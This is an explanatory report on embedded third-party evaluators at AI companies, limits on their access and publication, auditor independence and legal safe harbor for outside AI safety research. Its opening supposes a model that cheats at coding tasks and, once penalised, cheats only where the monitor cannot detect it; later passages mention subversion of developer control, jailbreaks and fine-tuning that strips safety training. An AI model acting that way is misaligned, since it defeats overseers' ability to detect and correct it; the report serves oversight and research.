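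Apollo Research therefore proposes a "training-run assessment", in which outsiders examine how a company turned a pretrained model into a finished one. They would look at checkpoints from different stages, the tasks, rewards and example answers used in training, records of what the model did, and how staff responded to warning signs. Seeing how the model changed could reveal things that examining only the final model wouldn't. Suppose a model learns early to cheat at coding tasks, and the company then penalises the cheating it catches. An early checkpoint might cheat openly, and a later one only where the company's monitor can't detect it. An evaluator who couldn't compare the two and had only the later checkpoint might find nothing.

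Apollo has an interest here, since it plans to carry out such assessments. The Hugging Face incident supports its case that evaluators need to look at internal models, but doesn't show that they would have caught the problem in time. OpenAI's own engineers had far more access than any evaluator is likely to get, and they missed the significance of what they saw for about two months. An outsider might have asked better questions, or might have been examining a different model.

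### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Its central promise, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), was that every frontier company would give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any agreement to pace AI development, and said that Anthropic would take it whether or not others did.

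OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised on September 12 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators that month.

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence made a weaker promise. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep this promise while showing its partner very little. In November, OpenAI presented its first agreements with evaluators as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and took this as a sign that the company was backing away from it.

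Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff and too many ties to the company. Gyges is plainly right about authority. A bank can't remove its supervisor, because the supervisor's powers come from the state. But Gyges's conclusion that METR can't be a meaningful check at all is too strong. An evaluator who can publish findings has some influence even without legal powers, and a company that expelled one after a critical report would have to explain why. The extent of that influence depends on what the evaluator can see and publish.

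### The minimum conditions and AEF-1

Less than a week after Altman's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum, which brings together organisations that test AI systems, published an open letter on what embedding should involve. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Joy Buolamwini. It sets five conditions:

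1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control, meaning the power to decide what their report says. AI companies do not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter. The company may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and has limited time to do so.
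4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, for instance by suing them, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk work, including private conversations with staff, except where this would expose customers' data.

The third condition's time limit prevents a company from delaying a report indefinitely, but the condition gives companies more room than it first appears to, because "intellectual property" is nearly as open-ended a reason as trade secrecy. The signatories also include staff of Transluce and METR, who do this kind of work and so know better than most people which conditions matter in practice. They would benefit if companies accepted those conditions.

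The letter cites AEF-1, a standard from the same forum, as an example of how to formalise such conditions. AEF-1 covers the terms of an evaluation, such as the evaluator's access and independence, and leaves the choice of tests to the evaluator. The letter names METR, Transluce and the biological-risk evaluator SecureBio as early adopters. An evaluator can use the standard to document its terms in the published report, so that readers can see, for example, who had the right to redact it. This makes weak terms visible but does not strengthen them. The signatories want conditions like these written into rules and enforced, and say that far more work is needed.

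### Five agreements

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15, 2026. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the four published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Another of the four, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

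| Agreement | Team and length | What the evaluators examine | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026; Amodei promised ongoing access | The risks of Anthropic's models, including how far AI speeds up its research | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records and some staff |
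| METR at OpenAI | The first of two planned assessments | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A team on site for six weeks from early December | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and written safety arguments |
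| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | How to monitor and debug training runs | The internals of models, through Goodfire's own software |

Anthropic's agreement comes closest to the September promises. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the METR team got company equipment and a place to work. Every evaluator at OpenAI has a narrower job. METR can set its own priorities there, but only within the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

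Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. An evaluator can request a document only if they know or suspect that it exists, and they often learn this from conversations among staff. OpenAI's head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, described the programme on X as giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may be true, but access to tools and models does not let evaluators read staff conversations.

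Some evaluators don't charge the companies they assess. METR's standard policy is to take no payment, though it accepts free use of the companies' models, a benefit it valued at about $400,000 for the Hugging Face investigation. Transluce is also working unpaid, and OpenAI is covering its computing and equipment costs. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks for a fair market rate and refuses any payment that depends on the result.

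OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Any company would want to do this before giving outsiders access to its systems. But OpenAI might see a researcher who has criticised it using information from former staff as a confidentiality risk, even if others see that researcher as a good investigator.

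The rules on talking to employees are stricter. OpenAI gave Apollo a list of approved employees. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

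OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. There is also a reasonable argument for requiring confirmation, because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong or out of date, and publishing it as a finding would be unfair to the company. But the procedure is least suited to sensitive disclosures, which outsiders most need to hear. Suppose an engineer who is not on the list wants to tell Apollo that their team turned off a monitor for a week. OpenAI will find out that the engineer wants to talk before Apollo hears about the monitor. An employee who knows this may well decide to say nothing. The Forum's letter asked for candid, direct conversations with staff, which these terms do not provide.

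OpenAI lets both Apollo and Transluce examine some unreleased models, but Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. METR was able to describe the behaviour of such a model in its August report, even though its visit lasted six days and Transluce's lasted six weeks.

Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve the company's training, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could well make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more than a critical report would, but it does little to help outsiders test the company's claims.

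### From a finding to a published report

Transluce has published the terms of its pilot in enough detail to work out what would happen to an unfavorable finding. Suppose it finds that one of OpenAI's deception tests gives a good score to a model that lies about the work it has done.

1. Transluce first has to come across the problem. It can review only the tests that OpenAI has selected. It can ask for others, but OpenAI decides, so a refusal could prevent the discovery altogether. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.
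2. It then has to confirm the problem before the six weeks run out. It can use some of its own tools and tests on the models available. If it needs anything else, such as the training data that may have taught the model to lie, it has to ask again.
3. What happens next depends on the model. If Transluce can show that a released model tells the same lies and passes the same test, it can publish. If it has seen the problem only in an internal model, the agreement prevents publication.
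4. OpenAI reads the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce has editorial control, so OpenAI can't rewrite the conclusion. It could ask Transluce to remove the transcripts, the design of the test and the failure rate, which would leave the conclusion without much evidence.
5. If Transluce objects, it goes first to its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. If that is not enough, Transluce can raise the matter with the committee directly.
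6. Transluce publishes its report, and the committee receives a complete version without redactions.

The bar on internal models in step 3 is the most serious restriction. It covers the kind of model that drove the Hugging Face incident, and a company that keeps its most capable models for internal use would also keep the findings about them from the public. OpenAI has a commercial reason for the rule, since a published result could reveal what its next product can do. Delaying publication until release would protect that interest just as well, at least for models that OpenAI plans to release.

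Redaction is a milder problem, because Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Readers would then know that something is missing, but not whether it would have made the finding look worse or merely explained it.

The committee gets to see everything, which is a strength of the agreement. Its members could order a fix or do nothing without the public ever learning of the problem or their decision. The terms Transluce has published do not require OpenAI to repair a faulty test or to reply to the report.

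### Control over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators deep access, but their agreements let the companies seek redactions before a report is published. Anthropic says it keeps some material private because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing and training. It wants evaluators to examine this material privately, then give the public their evidence and "reasoned conclusions". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that one of the principles OpenAI published in September was that companies should be able to fix a problem before an evaluator reveals it.

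Computer security researchers have long followed a similar rule, because attackers can exploit a flaw that the company has not yet fixed. The rule makes sense for flaws in a model's safeguards, but much less sense for a finding that a company ignored its own safety policy, which no attacker could exploit.

Two sets of reports on Anthropic show how redaction has worked in practice. On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR had begun under its earlier terms. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it entirely. It did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments. But the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report.

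Under the new agreement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, and it used that right on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

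Anthropic gave up some of its formal power over publication but removed far more material, because the second team had seen a great deal of confidential data, while the first reviewers knew little that was worth hiding. Wider access will usually lead to more redaction, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company is. The first arrangement was not better just because its report came out intact.

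The redactions still limit outside scrutiny. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts might reasonably reach a different conclusion from such ambiguous evidence, but they can't examine it. EconoTimes, citing TechCrunch, reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the METR agreement that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Outsiders can't repeat this analysis because only METR and Anthropic have seen the data.

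METR has the right to say that Anthropic made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the missing material, and it used this right fully. Its report has a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are.

The new terms also allowed METR to disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Companies set such thresholds themselves and judge whether they have reached them, so without an outsider who had seen the private data, nobody would have been in a position to question Anthropic's judgement.

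Some evidence suggests that the reports mattered outside the company. According to NPR, METR's findings on the speed of Anthropic's research raised concern in the field about AI systems that build more powerful successors, and led some people to call for new regulation. It is too early to say whether the reports changed anything Anthropic does.

### Apollo's complaint

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026), Apollo warned that embedding might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in a company's decisions. It proposed organising each assessment around specific safety claims that evidence could prove or disprove. In its pilot at OpenAI, which follows this plan, Apollo is to assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert control, that rigorous tests fail to provoke subversion, that models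 have never attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent any definite result. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called Meinke's account a mischaracterisation.

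The disagreement may arise partly because the pilot has two stages, with broad access promised for the first. But if Meinke is right, the pilot can't do what Apollo announced. Records from one part of one model's training might show whether that part rewarded subversion. They could provide very little evidence about whether models have attempted subversion during internal use. To test that claim, Apollo would need logs from across the company, because it covers every model and every task OpenAI's staff use them for.

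Apollo could make this complaint less than three weeks after the pilot's announcement because it had insisted on the right to publicly explain the limits of its work. It still plans to publish two reports, each with a list of the questions it could not assess.

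## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluators?

An outside evaluator with deep access can still write a lenient report. In most audit markets, the company under examination picks its auditor, negotiates the fee, and can hire someone else next year if it dislikes the report it receives. An auditor who wants to keep the client therefore has a reason to be lenient, and a reputation for leniency will attract more clients. The company doesn't have to offer a bribe or even complain, because auditors can guess which findings would be unwelcome.

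AI evaluators face this pressure even when they charge nothing, because they need access more than fees. Developers take part voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could make them lose access to future models. A rule that fees can't depend on the result does not solve this, since the company can still decline to invite the evaluator back.

### The Gujarat experiment

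The best evidence on this question comes from audits of factory pollution. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, began requiring heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor measured pollution on three visits and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

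In 2009 four economists began a two-year experiment with the regulator, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
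2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

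The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges re-measured a sample of those plants too.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the re-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

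The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they were randomly assigned and faced re-checks. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The estimate depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves it.

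The regulator's penalties probably explain the pattern, since honest reports changed the behaviour of plants that were likely to be penalised. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with below 10% for plants only slightly over the limit.

The regulator approved the changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds impact evaluations and supported the study. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors at random and plants pay a fixed price. So plants are paying for their audits again, but they can't choose the auditor or bargain over the fee.

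### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but that comparison was not randomised. An AI regulator that copied only the random assignment could not count on an 80% improvement.

The re-checks are the hardest part to copy in AI evaluation. A second laboratory can sample the same pipe and compare its reading with the first. Similarly, a second AI evaluator could repeat a test of whether a model can write attack code, if the company gave both evaluators the same model. But much of METR's work at Anthropic was weighing ambiguous evidence, and no measurement can show whether METR weighed it correctly. That also makes it impossible to pay evaluators for accuracy on such work.

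Random assignment works best when one auditor can easily replace another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation, with 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. These groups also specialise, so SecureBio's biologists can't easily replace Apollo in testing whether a model deceives its developers. A body that assigned evaluators by expertise might often have only one or two candidates. Evaluators would also need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor has to get to know a complicated client.

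Flat fees from a pool carry over easily to AI evaluation, but they don't guarantee evaluators access. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, yet about 30% of the plants submitted none in each year of the experiment. An AI company that can refuse an evaluator has much more freedom than those plants had.

The penalties may be the most important difference. AI evaluators report mainly to the company and the public, and no regulator routinely responds to their findings the way Gujarat's regulator responded to pollution readings. More honest AI evaluations might therefore change developers' behavior less than honest audits changed the behavior of the worst polluters.

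The dishonesty in Gujarat was also unusually crude, since auditors invented numbers. There is no comparable evidence against AI evaluators. Bias among them is more likely to affect which questions they ask and how bluntly they write, as METR's worry about losing future invitations suggests. That may be a smaller problem than fabrication, but re-checking their work would be less likely to catch it.

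### The evaluators' money and ties

AI evaluators generally get their money from both philanthropy and AI companies, though some, like METR, refuse company payments. According to Olson's *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026), many safety organisations also accept free use of the companies' models, employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and take money from funders concerned with human extinction. Free use is difficult to avoid, because evaluators have to run a model many times to test it. It is probably a weaker incentive than a fee, because evaluators can't use it to pay salaries.

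Some of the ties are personal. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That addresses the concern about that investigation, but METR has since agreed to further work at OpenAI, and the concern applies to that work unless the investigator stays out of it.

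Staff also move between companies and evaluators, and an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR. Olson reports that sceptics in the industry think METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic make it unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier company are well suited to evaluating its models. They are right about the skills, but the same people may also have friends at the company or own shares in it.

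Other critics object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its donors want to prevent human extinction, including extinction caused by AI. An evaluator who relies on such donors may overstate a danger or neglect more ordinary harms, whereas one who needs a company's goodwill may understate the danger. METR's finding of low catastrophic risk at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the idea that evaluators linked to effective altruism always predict disaster, though a critic of METR's ties to Anthropic could cite the same finding as evidence of leniency.

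Financial or social ties don't prove an evaluator's findings wrong. But if most evaluators share a few donors and a social circle, another evaluator from that circle adds less independent scrutiny than it appears to.

Commercial firms offer an alternative. Anthropic is working with Accenture, and the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi that many evaluations concentrate on performance and don't measure how often models create security holes in software. Firms like these can work without philanthropic funding, but they still depend on clients, as Gujarat's auditors did.

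Evaluators may also want to sell other services to the companies they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues call for a strict separation between auditing and consulting, and for auditors not to depend heavily on any one client. Other industries typically cap one client's share of an auditor's annual fees at 10% or 15%. Accenture could easily stay under that cap, but might find it harder to keep consulting separate. A small evaluator with four or five possible clients could more easily avoid consulting, but would struggle to stay under the cap. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't reduce the evaluator's dependence on the client's money.

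### Are government evaluators more independent?

A government evaluator doesn't need fees or donors. As of January 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, and Brundage and colleagues single it out for publishing a relatively large amount about its methods and findings. However, it relies on companies to give it access, as private evaluators do, and ministers control its budget.

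The US centre has much less money and less protection from politics. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science policy director, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both to help manage the centre.

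On November 8, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP cited two former officials who asked not to be named. The centre had no permanent leader. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August.

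Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. The end of publication seems the more serious loss, because other researchers can check a report for signs of political pressure only if it is published.

Governments can also check one another to some extent by evaluating AI jointly, since one government would struggle to suppress a finding that the others also had. In July 2025 the European Commission and eight countries, including Britain but not the United States, announced a joint evaluation of AI agents.

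### Comparing the remedies

Funding is probably the easiest part to fix. Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources, including an industry levy, a pool run by a regulator, and payments from insurers. A levy of 0.1% on OpenAI's reported cloud spending in 2025 would have raised about $16 million, more than CAISSI's yearly budget. Insurers have good reason to want accurate reports, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But that applies only to risks they cover, and a catastrophe could far exceed any policy. Brundage and colleagues say there is too little evidence to recommend one funding model yet.

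If a third party assigned evaluators and companies had to admit them, companies couldn't pick lenient ones. A company could still object to individual evaluators on security grounds, as OpenAI can with Transluce's team, but the third party would decide whether the objection was genuine.

Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between a company and an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues favour them in both directions, and would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit. They would still let recent employees do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor, because experts are scarce. A cooling-off period would not have addressed the marriage in the Hugging Face case. A public register of ties, with a rule that people with a tie step aside, would deal with it better.

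To accredit auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose graded certificates and an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Auditors in Gujarat could already lose their certificates and had limits on how long they could keep a client, but they still filed false reports in large numbers. An accrediting body would therefore need to inspect the auditors' actual work.

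Using several evaluators per question is the nearest substitute for Gujarat's re-checks. Two teams could study the same logs separately and publish their conclusions together. If they disagreed, readers would learn that the evidence was ambiguous or that one team had been too lenient. A second team uses scarce staff and exposes company secrets to more people, so it makes most sense for the few judgements on which a release depends. It would work better if the teams had different funders. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. Rivals would have little reason to be lenient, but they would gain from exaggerating faults and copying what they saw.

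### A standards body of the companies' own

The companies may try to organise some of this themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body before Amodei called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Curi reports that the White House favours self-policing, and that one official said the top companies "need to come to a consensus on what they want".

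A joint body could improve on private contracts by collecting a levy and assigning evaluators, so that no single company could drop a critic. But the companies would share an interest in standards they could all easily meet, and competitors might reasonably distrust standards written by the market leaders. The White House adviser David Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley already argue that a slowdown arranged by the leading laboratories could preserve their lead. Olson adds that self-regulation has a mixed record in technology, citing Meta's "largely toothless" Oversight Board.

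Much would depend on who appointed the body's board, whether the body could publish a finding that a member opposed, and how easily a member could leave. If a company could leave after a bad report, the body would have the same reason to be lenient as an evaluator who hopes to be invited back.

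## What can researchers test without a company's permission?

Researchers can study what a company has already released, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with facial recognition in 2018. They don't depend on an invitation that the company could withdraw, they choose their own questions, and no company edits the paper. But they usually see only a model's outputs, and they can't study models that a company keeps for internal use.

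### Accounts, donated chats, documents and open weights

The simplest method is to open an ordinary account, or pay for the API, and send prompts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many flaws that outsiders found in released models. Some attacks worked because safeguards were weak in languages with little training data. Others used a company's own fine-tuning service to remove a model's safety training without the company detecting it. These tests can prove that a flaw exists but may not show which part of the product is responsible. For instance, a refusal could come from the model, a separate filter or the interface.

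Researchers also can't see other people's conversations through their own accounts. Unlike many social media posts, chats with an AI model are private, so researchers have to ask users to donate theirs. If 20 of 1,000 donated chat histories contain dangerous medical advice, researchers know the chatbot gives such advice. But because volunteers are not a random sample, the share of all users who receive it could be far above or below 2%.

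Public documents can show what a company promises. Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven AI companies and found evidence of an appeals process for suspended accounts at only three. The policies did not show how the appeals turned out. Leaked documents might reveal that, but the leaker chooses which ones outsiders see, and the company may dispute the context.

Researchers can inspect, retrain and attack an open-weight model without risking an account suspension, which is why much of the independent testing in 2024 was on Meta's Llama 2. The results sometimes apply to closed models too. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of text that defeated the models' safeguards, and when they tried the strings on ChatGPT, many also worked. Closed models are trained differently and may have extra filters, so a flaw found in Llama is a reason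 to test ChatGPT but doesn't show that ChatGPT has it.

### How companies can stop uninvited research

Terms of service are the most direct obstacle. In 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The companies wanted to deter criminals, but researchers also have to use jailbreaks to test safeguards. A company could close a researcher's account without giving a reason, or sue. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned users that if they deliberately infringed copyright and it cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's access if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

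Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its system had a "visual plagiarism problem". A suspended researcher can lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and the company may block their credit card and email address from new accounts. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the other cases to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge how common suspensions were or whether the companies had good reasons.

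Enforcement was often lax, at least at OpenAI, but a rarely enforced rule can still deter a researcher who needs the account for all their other work. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers chose milder attacks to study, or shared their findings only with close contacts. This evidence could overstate the problem, because it comes from informal conversations among people who were campaigning for a change, or understate it, because it leaves out anyone who gave up on the research altogether.

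Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to a jailbreak. In 2024 OpenAI argued that the *New York Times* had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright lawsuit. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges over good-faith security research, as CyberScoop recounts, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

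Undisclosed changes to a model are a less obvious obstacle. A company can alter or retire the model behind an API at any time. If a second team then fails to repeat a result, outsiders can't tell whether the first team was wrong or the model had changed. Cost also limits who can do this work, since few university groups could pay for as much model use as METR got free in the Hugging Face investigation.

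Some companies run access programmes that offer researchers free credits or deeper access to released models. These programmes reduce costs, but the company picks the researchers. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing OpenAI's staff improved an applicant's chances, and some applicants never heard back. Because the programmes are voluntary, a company can also end them. Boutopoulou (2026) recalls in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying its platforms, a year later.

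### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two commitments. One is a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat the research as authorised under the computer-misuse law, bring no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the tests. Most importantly, the company would not be the sole judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic had kept that power in their existing policies, so either could have called an embarrassing study bad faith.

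A company can't promise immunity from prosecution. In some countries, generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose, and only a government can exempt testers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), addressed to American policymakers, pointed out that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

The technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts, and a company could provide it in two ways. It could let universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and give them API keys. Each key would be traceable to the institution, which would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's user data. Alternatively, the company could keep control of access but explain its suspensions, hear appeals under published criteria,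 and restore the accounts of genuine researchers. Companies would probably be more willing to adopt an appeals process, but a researcher would still lose access during an appeal, and the company might replace the model in that time.

### Would protection for testers also protect misuse?

Longpre and colleagues say the protection would depend on what a person did, which a court or reviewer can check afterwards, so someone caught asking a model how to make a pathogen could not get it just by claiming to be testing the model. Testers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), leave other people's data alone and obey the law. Someone who wanted the pathogen would be unlikely to report the flaw. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report security flaws, similarly denies protection to research done for extortion.

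Waiting to see whether a tester reports the flaw works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions. A company loses little by waiting to sue, because a lawsuit always comes after the event. But a suspension can stop a dangerous conversation halfway through. If companies exempted anyone who claimed to be a researcher, a dishonest person might get harmful instructions before anyone reviewed the account. Vetting people in advance therefore makes sense for tests involving pathogens or cyberattacks, while an appeals process should be enough for tests of bias or plagiarism.

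Vetting could bring back the favouritism that the safe harbor is meant to reduce. Longpre and colleagues concede that a company might accept only a few partner institutions or leave out the more critical ones. The artist whom Midjourney suspended might have struggled to find an institution to vouch for him.

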